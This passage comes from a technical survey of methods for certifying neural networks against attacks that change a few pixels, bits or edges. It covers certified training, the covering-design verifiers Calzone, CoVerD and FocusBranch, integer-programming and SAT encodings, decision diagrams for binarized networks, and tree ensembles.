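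Zügner and Günnemann found that applying the standard cross-entropy loss to the worst-case bounds keeps rewarding larger margins even after the network is robust, which makes the network overconfident. Their alternative adds a penalty to the ordinary loss only while the bound on the margin is below a target. The target corresponds to a worst-case confidence of 90% in the known label for labelled nodes, and 60% in the network's own prediction, which may be wrong, for unlabelled nodes. On Citeseer, training with this loss allowed 76% of nodes to be certified at t = 12, compared with 58% for cross-entropy applied to the bounds.

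| Dataset | Certified at t = 12, ordinary training | Certified at t = 12, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% and 83% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% and 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% and 86% |

The limit per node was 1% of the features, or about 29 flips on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. The attacker could make at most 12 flips in total, so the limit per node could matter only on PubMed.

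Accuracy on unlabelled nodes hardly changed, whereas Chiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks became less accurate as the training budget grew. One likely reason is that 12 flips are a small change to a neighbourhood where each node has hundreds or thousands of features. The graph networks also had only one hidden layer, so there were few layers over which the bounds could loosen.

Experiments by Deng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such training improves robustness itself and how much it only tightens the bounds. One of their MNIST networks is an existing network retrained for l0 budgets with auto_LiRPA's settings for certified training. The table gives numbers of images out of 100.

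| Network | Not broken by known attacks, t = 5 | Proven robust, t = 5 | Not broken by known attacks, t = 6 | Proven robust, t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 47 | 59 | 13 |
| Retrained | 70 | 61 | 60 | 29 |

Retraining barely changed how many images resisted attack, but it considerably increased the number of proofs. In this case, training seems mostly to have made the network easier to verify. (The proofs come from a verifier that splits the l0 ball into smaller cases, so they don't measure the top-t bound alone.)

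### Requiring some changes in a chosen place

Deng and colleagues also extended the top-t bound to attacks in which at most t − l of the changed pixels may lie outside a chosen set S. If the attacker uses the full budget, at least l changes must fall inside S. The verifier still only has to sort the contributions to find the optimum. It takes the l largest inside S, then the t − l largest among all remaining pixels, inside or outside S.

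For example, let eight pixels be able to lower a linear function by the following amounts:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

With t = 4 and no further condition, the attacker changes pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, for a total reduction of 30. If S contains pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, and l = 2, the attacker has to change pixels 1 and 7 and can then add pixels 2 and 4, so the total reduction is only 22. A verifier can divide the l0 ball into cases like this one that together cover every possible attack. If the linear function is the same, the bound in each case is at least as tight as the bound for the whole ball.

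## Third approach: divide the possible changes into groups and verify each

When a region is too large to verify, a verifier can replace it with many smaller ones, provided that together they contain every input the attacker can reach. The top-t bound needs this division on most image networks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the bound to whole images with one pixel allowed to change (t = 1). For a fully connected MNIST network, it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that are robust. For three convolutional MNIST networks, it did so for between 36 and 57 of about 94. It proved none for a larger MNIST network, two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), or one trained on CIFAR-10.

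Checking one box for each choice of t pixels would take far too long, since a 28 × 28 image has about 16 billion such choices at t = 4. The verifiers in this section therefore check many choices at once.

### Covering designs

Suppose an attacker can change any two of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. There are six possible pairs, but three groups of pixels are enough to cover them:

| Group | Pairs it contains |
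|---|---|
| {1, 3, 7} | 1 and 3, 1 and 7, 3 and 7 |
| {1, 3, 8} | 1 and 3, 1 and 8, 3 and 8 |
| {3, 7, 8} | 3 and 7, 3 and 8, 7 and 8 |

If the network's label stays the same however the three pixels in a group change, it also stays the same when only two of them change. Three proofs can therefore replace six. Two groups of three would not be enough because they would share a pair, and so cover only five of the six pairs.

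Such a collection of groups is a covering design, and its groups are called blocks. For n pixels and a budget of t, every set of t pixels must lie inside at least one block. Any attack that changes at most t pixels therefore stays within some block, so if the verifier proves the network robust to changes within each block, the network is robust over the whole l0 ball.

The method saves work because a box verifier can often handle far more than t free pixels. A block of 34 pixels contains 46,376 sets of four, so for a 784-pixel image and t = 4, about 337,000 such blocks could in principle cover all 16 billion sets. A covering with blocks of b pixels needs at least (n/b)^t blocks, so doubling the block size divides this minimum by 2^t, or 32 at t = 5. But larger blocks are harder to verify, so the choice of block size has to balance the number of blocks against the share of proofs that fail.

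### Calzone: split the blocks that fail

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) introduced the first verifier of this kind, Calzone, in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*. As Shapira and colleagues describe it, Calzone puts the blocks of a first covering on a stack and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a block from the stack and check its box with the linear bound verifier GPUPoly.
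2. If the proof succeeds, go on to the next block.
3. If the proof fails and the block has more than t pixels, put smaller blocks on the stack that together cover all its sets of t pixels.
4. If the proof fails and the block has exactly t pixels, give its box to an exact mixed-integer solver.

If the stack runs empty, the network is robust. An attacker can reach every input in a box that has only t free pixels, so any counterexample the solver finds is a real attack. Calzone is therefore sound and complete.

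The block sizes determine the running time. Before verification starts, Calzone draws 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels and measures how often GPUPoly proves them and how long each check takes. It then uses dynamic programming to choose a decreasing series of block sizes with the lowest expected total time, including the extra work after failed checks.

The main weakness of Calzone is its first covering. The smallest covering is unknown for most combinations of n, b and t. Calzone takes good published coverings and extends them to the size of an image, which adds many unnecessary blocks. On average, its coverings of 784 pixels have 4 times as many blocks as the best general lower bound at t = 4, and 8.4 times as many at t = 5. At t = 5, Calzone often fails to finish within five hours.

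### CoVerD: blocks of unequal size

Finite geometry provides much smaller coverings. The simplest example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines of three points each:

{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}.

Every pair of points lies on exactly one line, so the lines cover all 21 pairs without repeating any. Larger geometries cover larger sets of points in the same way, with little repetition, but they exist only for certain numbers of points. None has exactly 784 points, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, or 1,024, the number in a CIFAR-10 image.

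CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira and colleagues built on Calzone, uses a geometry with more points than there are pixels. It assigns the pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes the remaining points from the blocks. Any t pixels that shared a block still share it, so the result remains a covering. In the Fano plane, keeping points 3, 5, 6 and 7 leaves the six pairs of these points and one empty block. Keeping points 1, 2, 3 and 4 leaves {1, 2, 4}, three pairs and three single points.

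The blocks now differ in size. CoVerD leaves them as they are rather than padding the small ones and splitting the large ones, because small blocks are easier to verify and the verifier may succeed with large ones too.

Blocks of unequal size can also cover more sets of pixels than equal blocks with the same average size. Two blocks of 34 pixels contain 92,752 sets of four pixels between them, while one block of 24 and one of 44 contain 146,377. This is how CoVerD can cover a 784-pixel image at t = 4 with 292,561 blocks that average 34.1 pixels, although equal blocks of 34 pixels would require at least 337,000.

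CoVerD has many geometries to choose from, and some are too large to build just for comparison. One that it used at t = 5 has 1,508,598 points, and storing its blocks would take 124 GB. But Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean and variance of the block sizes don't depend on which points remain. Every point lies in the same number of blocks, so deleting any given number of points removes the same number of entries in total, and this fixes the mean. Every two points also lie together in the same number of blocks, which fixes the variance. If the geometry has N points and blocks of B points, the mean size after deletion is

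μ = nB/N

and the variance is

μ · (1 + (n − 1)(B − 1)/(N − 1) − μ).

The block sizes roughly follow a bell curve with this mean and variance. CoVerD can therefore predict how many blocks of each size a covering will have. From samples like Calzone's, it also knows the average time c(b) to check a block of b pixels and the share p(b) of such blocks that it can prove. With N(b) for the predicted number of blocks of size b, and R(b) for the expected time to deal with one that fails, the predicted running time is

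Σ N(b) · ( c(b) + (1 − p(b)) · R(b) ), summed over all block sizes b.

Shapira and colleagues follow one run in detail, for a fully connected MNIST network at t = 4. CoVerD compared 50 candidate coverings, including these two:

| | Smaller blocks | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Mean block size | 34.1 pixels | 41.3 pixels |
| Share of blocks near that size proven | 94.05% | 65.85% |
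| Time per check | 16.19 ms | 16.96 ms |
| Predicted total time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

A single check takes about as long for either block size. The covering with larger blocks has fewer than half as many blocks, but roughly 47,000 of them would fail, compared with about 17,000 of the smaller ones. CoVerD selected the smaller blocks and proved the image robust in 23.5 minutes, close to the predicted time. It called GPUPoly 659,326 times, and 44% of these calls were for blocks of the first covering. No block needed the exact solver.

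During the run, CoVerD constructs the blocks one at a time and computes only the points that represent pixels, so it never stores the whole geometry. Each GPU generates and checks its own share of the blocks.

On average, CoVerD verified robust images only 1.3 times faster than Calzone at t = 3, but 2.8 times faster at t = 4 and 5.1 times faster at t = 5. The next table shows how much work the coverings save on a small convolutional MNIST network.

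| t | Sets of t pixels | Average GPUPoly calls per image proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 9,937 |
| 4 | 16 billion | 171,848 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 1.73 million |
| 6 | 320 trillion | 5.86 million |

The averages for large t probably understate the growth, because they leave out images that CoVerD could not finish within five hours.

Colour images remained difficult. For the CIFAR-10 network, CoVerD needed an average of 5.8 million calls to GPUPoly and 1,934 to the exact solver per robust image, even at t = 3.

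### Keeping the budget inside each block

Both Calzone and the original CoVerD check a box for each block. In a block of 34 pixels, the box lets all 34 change at once, although the attacker may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore replaced the box with an l0 ball restricted to the block and used the top-t bound to verify it.

They compared the two methods on random blocks of up to 200 pixels and budgets of up to six, for three networks and one image each. The top-t bound never proved a smaller share of blocks than the box did, and often proved more, especially when t was small or the block was large. Being able to verify larger blocks makes a large difference because the number of blocks needed falls quickly as their size grows. For example, making blocks 30% larger would reduce the minimum number at t = 5 by a factor of about 3.7.

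On the hardest of CoVerD's tests, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran every test three times with different random seeds, using eight GPUs and a five-hour limit per image. They left out images on which the original CoVerD timed out in all three runs. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

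### FocusBranch: limit the changes outside a chosen set

A block contains all the changes in an attack. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, uses looser cases, called nodes. Each node has a focus set S of pixels and a level l, and permits at most t − l changed pixels outside S.

In an image with eight pixels and a budget of t = 4, the node with S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2 includes an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 lie outside S. It does not include an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of them lie outside S. When l = t, no pixel outside S can change, so S works like a block in CoVerD. When l = 0, the node is the entire l0 ball.

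FocusBranch tries to prove a node with linear bound propagation. If it fails, it splits the node in one of two ways:

- If S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers all sets of l pixels within S and makes each block a new focus set at the same level. In the example, this gives {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all at level 2.
- If S has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each of the pixels 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

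A node that has exactly t focus pixels at level t can't be split further, and FocusBranch gives it to an exact solver.

The previous section showed how to bound a node by sorting contributions. In its example, pixels 1 to 8 could lower a linear function by 3, 9, 1, 8, 7, 6, 2 and 1, which gives these bounds for the nodes above:

| Focus set | Level | Pixels in the worst case | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
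| None (the whole ball) | 0 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 30 |
| {1, 3, 7, 8} | 2 | 1, 7, 2, 4 | 22 |
| {1, 3, 7} | 2 | 1, 7, 2, 4 | 22 |
| {1, 3, 8} | 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 21 |
| {3, 7, 8} | 2 | 7, 3, 2, 4 | 20 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 21 |
| {1, 3, 7} | 3 | 1, 3, 7, 2 | 15 |

Splitting helps because FocusBranch recalculates the bounds of every neuron for each node. With fewer possible changes, these bounds are tighter, which improves the network's final bound. If the linear function stayed the same, splitting would not help. The attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 would belong to another node, such as the one with S = {2, 4} and l = 2, and the reduction there would still be 30.

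At low levels, one proof covers many attacks. In a 784-pixel image with t = 5, a node with a single focus pixel at level 1 covers the 15.5 billion sets of five pixels that include it. If all 784 such nodes pass, the image is proven robust. However, nodes at level 1 are hard to prove because up to four other changes can fall anywhere in the image.

FocusBranch can also reuse proofs. The node {1, 3, 7} at level 3 lies entirely inside each of the level-2 nodes {1, 3}, {1, 7} and {3, 7}. Once FocusBranch proves any one of these, it can skip {1, 3, 7}, even if it failed to prove the other two.

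Before verification starts, a planner samples nodes of different sizes and levels to estimate how often they pass and how long they take. It then chooses the starting level and the splits with the lowest predicted total time. If the planner always chose level t, FocusBranch would follow the same scheme as CoVerD with the top-t bound.

### A similar search for sparse signals

Deng and colleagues say that *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar scheme, growing a set one element at a time. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The aim was to prove that a neural network correctly identifies the positions of these entries, called the signal's support, for every signal with a given number of non-zero entries.

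That verifier adds positions in numerical order and fixes every position it skips at zero. If it has chosen positions 3 and 7, for example, then 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 must be zero. When the support is complete, it splits the range of the remaining values, whereas FocusBranch calls an exact solver.

Fixing the skipped positions keeps the cases from overlapping and can slightly tighten the bounds. Deng and colleagues chose not to do this in FocusBranch because it would prevent them from reusing proofs. If the proof for {3, 7} assumed that pixel 1 was unchanged, it would not cover an attack on {1, 3, 7}.

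### How many more images FocusBranch proves

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. To avoid wasting time on images that are not robust, they first removed those for which they already knew a successful attack within the budget. Some of the remaining images, called candidates, may also be vulnerable, so even a perfect verifier might not prove them all robust.

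The table adds up their results for the 11 networks that they tested at every budget.

| t | Candidates | Proven by FocusBranch | Proven by CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD, which uses boxes, proved only 100 images robust at t = 5. At t = 6, FocusBranch's success rate fell from 87% to 57%, and on one Fashion-MNIST network it proved just 4 of 47 candidates robust.

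Deng and colleagues had trained five of the 11 networks for few-pixel robustness, which generally makes networks easier to verify. Without these five, FocusBranch still leads at t = 5, with 321 proofs from 387 candidates, compared with 205 for CoVerD with top-t.

An ablation on one fully connected network at t = 5 shows how much each kind of split contributes. FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 candidates in its normal form, 49 when it always started from the whole ball and added pixels one at a time, and 56 when it always started at level t and only split focus sets. Deng and colleagues picked this network because the planner uses low and high starting levels about equally often on it, so the result may not hold for other networks.

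On convolutional networks, the planner almost always starts at level t because low-level nodes have loose bounds. An early neuron depends on a small window of pixels, and if even one change can fall anywhere, it can hit the most influential pixel in that window.

FocusBranch therefore works much like CoVerD with top-t on these networks, and most of its advantage there comes from batching (checking many nodes at once on a GPU). Deng and colleagues repeated the tests with a single GPU and no parallel processing, at t = 5 and t = 6 for most networks and only at t = 3 for two of them. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 images and CoVerD with top-t verified 155. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified more images, 292 compared with 197.

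Small differences in these single-GPU results mean little. For one network at t = 5, FocusBranch proved 15 images and CoVerD with top-t proved 18. In a repeated run with the same settings, they proved 18 and 12. Deng and colleagues attribute the change to small variations in measured time, which can lead the planners to choose different block sizes. They have since changed how FocusBranch makes its estimates to prevent this.

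The results also depend on the time limit. Deng and colleagues stopped most runs after 30 minutes, while earlier tests of CoVerD allowed five hours, which would have let it prove more images robust. All these verifiers are complete, so they would reach the same results with unlimited time. The comparison therefore shows how many images each can prove robust in half an hour.

The two remaining networks are harder for the method. One is a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, more than seven times as many as any other in the tests. With a limit of one hour, FocusBranch proved 8 of 9 candidates at t = 3, taking 13 minutes on average, while CoVerD with top-t proved 7. The other is a CIFAR-10 network with only 4,852 neurons. It is hard to verify because its images are in colour, so changing three pixels can alter nine values. FocusBranch proved 4 of 5 candidates at t = 3. Shapira and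 Drachsler-Cohen's verifier proved 3, but that figure comes from their own earlier runs on a different machine and excludes proofs that took longer than 30 minutes. On both networks the bounds are so loose that FocusBranch relies heavily on the exact solver, whereas across all 13 networks only 7.4% of the proven images needed it.

Deng and colleagues left the library auto_LiRPA out of the comparison because it marked some images as robust even though the researchers already had successful attacks on them. The theory behind the library is sound, but its code for l0 balls is written for inputs between 0 and 1, and some of the test networks rescale their inputs to a different range.

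### From pixels to binary flags

The published tests of these verifiers all use images, but the coverings depend only on which features change, so they would work equally well for the flags in a malware report.

The last step would be even easier, because when only t binary flags can change, there are just 2^t inputs, or 32 at t = 5, and the verifier can run the network on each instead of calling a solver. In larger blocks, fractional values could still cause false alarms. Splitting would eventually remove these, but if they are common, the verifier may have to split an enormous number of blocks first.

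## Fourth approach: keep the changes discrete inside the solver

Calzone, CoVerD and FocusBranch themselves divide the possible changes into cases and leave only the hardest to an exact solver. A solver that handles discrete variables can instead be given the whole problem at once. If the problem requires a flag to be 0 or 1, the solver can't return a counterexample in which the flag is 0.5. But it may have to search an enormous number of combinations.

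### The attack as an integer program

A mixed-integer program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. For a budget of t, let yi be the altered value of feature i, which starts at xi and ranges from ai to bi. A variable zi records whether the attacker may change the feature:

−zi(xi − ai) ≤ yi − xi ≤ zi(bi − xi)

z1 + z2 + … + zk ≤ t

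zi is 0 or 1.

If zi is 0, both limits are zero and the feature keeps its value. If zi is 1, the feature can take any value in its range. The three channels of a colour pixel share one zi.

Each ReLU needs a switch too. If its input h lies between l < 0 and u > 0 and its output is a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ h − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

Setting s to 1 forces a = h, and setting it to 0 forces a = 0. These are called big-M constraints, after the large constant M (here u or −l) that disables each constraint at one of the two values of s. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this as the most widely used formulation for ReLU networks. The formulation is exact because, as *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) points out, once the input is fixed, the constraints permit only the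 network's own output.

The solver minimizes the margin over each rival label, and the network is robust if every minimum is positive. The solver starts by letting the switches take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If the resulting bound is too weak, it picks a switch with a fractional value, solves the problem separately with that switch set to 0 and to 1, and repeats.

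*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) emphasizes that the amount of branching depends on the constants l and u. When s is fractional, the last two constraints on a combine into a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the ReLU relaxation used in linear bound propagation. If h ranges from −1 to 1 and the program uses those values for l and u, this line is 0.5 above the ReLU's graph at h = 0. If the program uses −100 and 100 instead, the line is 50 above the graph. Computing l and u with the top-t bound is therefore worthwhile even with an exact solver. If the bounds show that h never changes sign, the neuron needs no switch.

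Large constants can also cause wrong answers. Solvers use rounded arithmetic and typically accept a switch value such as 0.00001 as zero. With u = 10,000, that value lets a ReLU that should be off output 0.1. Deng and colleagues therefore make FocusBranch's guarantee conditional on the solver being sound.

### Fractional switches give back the convex hull

If each zi may take any value from 0 to 1, the inputs the program allows are exactly the convex hull of the l0 ball. The smallest zi that satisfies the constraints is the fraction of the available room that the feature has moved, which is the scaled distance in the theorem of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen. Suitable zi therefore exist exactly when the scaled distances add up to at most t, which is the theorem's condition. For a colour pixel, the smallest zi is the largest scaled distance among the channels, as in the theorem.

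This only works if the program uses the exact distance from xi to its bound in each direction. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the simpler limit |yi − xi| ≤ zi(bi − ai) would relax to the uncorrected l1 limit, which is looser than the hull. The program would still be exact with whole-number switches, but the solver would start from a worse bound.

*Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) relaxes an attack that can change at most k inputs, and the resulting bound also includes the top-t sum, here the sum of the k largest weighted effects.

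Branching on zi removes the extra points between separate attacks. In the earlier example with two black pixels, t = 1 and the margin 0.4 − min(x1, x2), the spurious counterexample (0.5, 0.5) requires z1 = z2 = 0.5. If the solver sets z1 to 0, the first pixel stays at 0. If it sets z1 to 1, the budget is used up and the second pixel stays at 0. The margin is 0.4 in both cases, so branching once on z1 completes the proof.

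For binary features, the program has to require yi itself to be 0 or 1. If only zi were discrete, then in the example of a network with a single bit as its input, z = 1 would still allow the value 0.5, where the margin is negative. Once the yi are binary, the zi are unnecessary, because the budget becomes a single linear inequality in the bits. For word replacement, the weights on the permitted substitutes become 0/1 variables.

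The ReLU constraints can be loose even when the inputs are discrete. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) from two bits outputs 0 at (1, 0), but with l = −1, u = 1 and a fractional s, the constraints allow any output up to 0.5. To remove this error, the solver has to branch on s or recompute l and u after fixing the bits.

### Binarized networks as logical formulas

In a binarized neural network, the weights and activations also take only two values, usually −1 and 1. This saves memory and power on small devices, and it makes the whole computation discrete if the inputs are bits.

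Each neuron then only counts how many of its inputs match the signs of its weights. Suppose a neuron has weights +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1 and switches on if its weighted sum is at least zero. If the inputs −1 and +1 are written as bits 0 and 1, the neuron switches on when at least three of these five conditions hold: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0. This is called a cardinality constraint. An l0 ball of bit strings can be described by the same kind of constraint, and the one in this example describes the 16 strings within Hamming distance 2 of 11100. A method that can encode the neurons can therefore also encode the limit on how many bits the attacker may change.

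*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first exact translation of such networks into logic. A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The encoding counts using variables r(i, j), each of which is true if at least j of the first i conditions hold. So r(i, j) is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if condition i holds and r(i − 1, j − 1) is true. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs about 5,000 of these variables. The formulas for a network with 500 hidden neurons averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

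In the tests, every pixel's grey value (a whole number from 0 to 255) could change at once by up to 1, 3 or 5, with no l0 budget. The network first turns each grey value into a bit, so only the bits of pixels close to the threshold can flip, but all of those can flip together. The allowed changes therefore form a box over some of the bits, as in the PDF properties. Narodytska and colleagues note that the encoding accepts any linear limit on the change, so adding a Hamming budget would take only one more counter.

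With changes of up to 5, the SAT solver decided 191 of 200 MNIST images within five minutes each, while an integer-programming solver decided 165. On digits with photographic backgrounds, a variant that searched the first layer separately proved 138 of 200 images robust to changes of 1, but only 21 to changes of 3 and 4 to changes of 5.

### Better integer programs

Integer programming has since become better at verifying such networks. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) limit the l1 size of the change to MNIST images and let each pixel change in steps of 1/255. For binary inputs, the l1 size would equal the Hamming distance. For greyscale pixels, the l1 ball contains the l0 ball of the same radius, so a proof for an l1 budget of 6.5 covers every attack on up to six pixels, as well as many attacks that change hundreds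 of pixels slightly.

Kim and Luedtke make three changes. First, they solve one program instead of nine and select the rival label within it, using a 0/1 variable for each label.

The second is to look for neurons that the attacker can't switch. Because the weights are −1, 0 or 1, an l1 budget of 6 can change a first-layer neuron's weighted sum of pixel values by at most 6. If the sum is more than 6 away from the threshold, the program can treat the neuron's output as a constant. These constants help to fix neurons in the next layer.

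The third change is to look for pairs of neurons that can't take certain values together. If two neurons can each be on but never at the same time, the constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 1 is added to the program. Interval bounds lose this kind of information. Checking a pair means solving a smaller integer program that covers one layer and has no big-M constraints.

The table shows averages (shifted geometric means) over 445 test problems with a time limit of one hour.

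| Integer program | Problems decided | Time | Branch-and-bound nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program for all rival labels | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| Also fixing neurons | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| Also adding constraints on pairs | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

The benefit grows with depth. On a network with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, adding both kinds of constraint raised the average l1 budget the program could verify from 2.2 to 3.9. With nine separate programs, the average was only 0.6. On the smallest network, with two layers of 100, every version averaged 7.2. Each average covers only ten images.

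### Counting the inputs that fool a network

An integer program or a SAT solver finds one adversarial input or proves that none exists. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) counts all the adversarial inputs within a given Hamming distance of a binary image.

Their tool uses binary decision diagrams, which test one bit at a time and follow one arrow for 0 and another for 1 until they reach a final yes or no. Paths can merge when what remains to be checked is the same. For a Hamming ball, the diagram only has to track the current position and the number of flips so far. At t = 5 on a 784-bit image, fewer than 5,000 nodes can represent 2.4 trillion strings.

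BDD4BNN builds diagrams for the network's layers and combines them, considering only the values that earlier layers can produce. This gives one diagram per label, containing the strings in the ball that receive that label. The tool counts these strings by working back from the end of the diagram and adding up the number of accepted strings below each node, which takes time proportional to the diagram's size.

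Building the diagrams is the slow part. The table compares a 100-bit network, with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, to a 784-bit network, with hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50. Times and node counts are averages over ten images per network.

| t | Strings, 100 bits | Time | Nodes | Strings, 784 bits | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.14 s | 6,147 | 307,721 | 5.5 s | 3,128 |
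| 3 | 167,000 | 2.0 s | 125,000 | 80 million | 5.7 s | 22,000 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 45 s | 1.7 million | 16 billion | 6.6 s | 86,000 |
| 5 | 79 million | 19 min | 21 million | 2.4 trillion | 12 s | 557,000 |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 3.5 h | 172 million | 320 trillion | 4.0 min | 2.9 million |

On the 100-bit network, the diagrams hardly compress the ball. At t = 4, evaluating this small network on all 4.1 million strings would probably take less time than building the diagram. At t = 6, one of the ten runs exceeded the eight-hour limit. But on the 784-bit network, fewer than 3 million nodes replace 320 trillion evaluations.

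Zhang and colleagues find that the number of neurons per layer matters more than the number of inputs. Widening only the first layer of the 784-bit network from 30 to 50 neurons increased the time at t = 5 from 12 seconds to nearly 7 minutes. On a 100-bit network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, all ten runs ran out of memory at t = 6.

On the 784-bit network, eight of the ten images were robust to at least six flips. Another was classified correctly but could be misclassified after a single flip, and the last was misclassified with no bits flipped. The average share of adversarial inputs can be misleading because it combines such different images. On the 100-bit network in the table, the average was 45% at t = 4, but the network misclassified six of the ten images with no bits flipped.

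An earlier tool, NPAQ, estimates these counts with a SAT-based method. BDD4BNN was on average 5 to 1,340 times faster, depending on the setting tested. NPAQ guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time, but its estimates were that close in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%. With so few cases, the shortfall could be due to chance.

A count is more informative about random errors than about attacks. If one string in a trillion fools the network, random bit flips will almost never produce it, but an attacker who can search needs only that one. (Flips in a network's stored weights, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, verify, are a separate problem because the input stays the same.)

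### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some noise terms can only be −1 or 1. These terms let an abstract domain represent the discrete choices of an integer program.

When all flags start at 0, the earlier constrained zonotope becomes exact if each flag's noise term is restricted to −1 or 1. The budget equation stays the same, and its additional term s can still take any value from −1 to 1. If j flags are on, the equation gives s = (2j − t)/t, which is in that range if and only if j ≤ t, so the set contains exactly the permitted bit strings.

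A ReLU also fits this format. Its graph between l and u has two straight pieces, and one binary term can select between them. The network's output set is then exact, but each ReLU of uncertain sign adds a binary term. A tool still has to solve an integer program to check whether the set contains a negative margin. The representation is useful when the output feeds into another calculation, such as the next step of a control system, because the same set can be passed on.

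### Tree ensembles

Decision trees are common in malware detection and other tabular tasks. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as "is feature 7 below 0.3?", and ends at a leaf with a score. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) formulates the search for the smallest successful change as a mixed-integer program. The program has one 0/1 variable per distinct test and variables that select one leaf per tree. Constraints keep the test results consistent, since a feature below 0.3 must also be below 0.5.

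Even a continuous feature is effectively discrete here, because the trees' output depends only on which thresholds the feature has crossed. A feature with four thresholds has five distinguishable values.

The difficulty can depend on how the attacker's budget measures change. The simplest case is an ensemble of stumps, which are trees that each test one feature, so the total score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. For an l0 budget of t, the verifier finds the largest reduction in the score that each feature can cause and adds up the t largest. This is the same calculation as the top-t bound, but here it gives the exact answer for the whole classifier.

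An l1 budget is harder. Suppose three features can lower the score by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and each has to move by as much as it lowers the score. With an l1 budget of 1, choosing the largest reduction first leaves 0.4, which is too little for either of the others, although those two together would lower the score by 1. Choosing which features to change is therefore a knapsack problem. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that exact verification of stumps takes polynomial time for l0 and l∞ but is NP-complete for every lp measure in between, including l1 and l2.

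### Flipped edges in a graph

The graph network methods in earlier sections let the attacker change node features. Robustness to added or removed edges is harder to verify because edges determine how the features combine.

In a simple message-passing network, each node adds up messages from its neighbours. Let Auv be 1 if nodes u and v are connected and 0 if not. In the first layer, node v receives the sum of Auv·W·xu over all other nodes u, which is linear in the edge variables because the features xu are known. In the second layer, it receives the sum of Auv·W′·hu, where hu is node u's first-layer output. Since hu also depends on the edges, the verifier has to handle products of variables.

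As a result, the effect of adding several edges is no longer the sum of their separate effects. Suppose node 3 has features that would change the label of node 1, but the two are not connected. Adding an edge from 3 to 2 and another from 2 to 1 carries those features to node 1 in two layers, while either edge alone does not. Summing the effects of single edges would miss this attack.

An integer program can represent each product exactly. If A is 0 or 1 and h lies between l and u, the product p = A·h satisfies

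l·A ≤ p ≤ u·A and h − u(1 − A) ≤ p ≤ h − l(1 − A).

These constraints force p to be 0 when A = 0 and h when A = 1. When A is fractional, they can allow a range of values for p. For example, if h is bounded between 0 and 2, then A = 0.5 and h = 1 allow any p from 0 to 1, although the true product is 0.5. The number of products is also a problem, since a graph with 1,000 nodes and 16 values per node has about 16 million in one layer if every edge may change.

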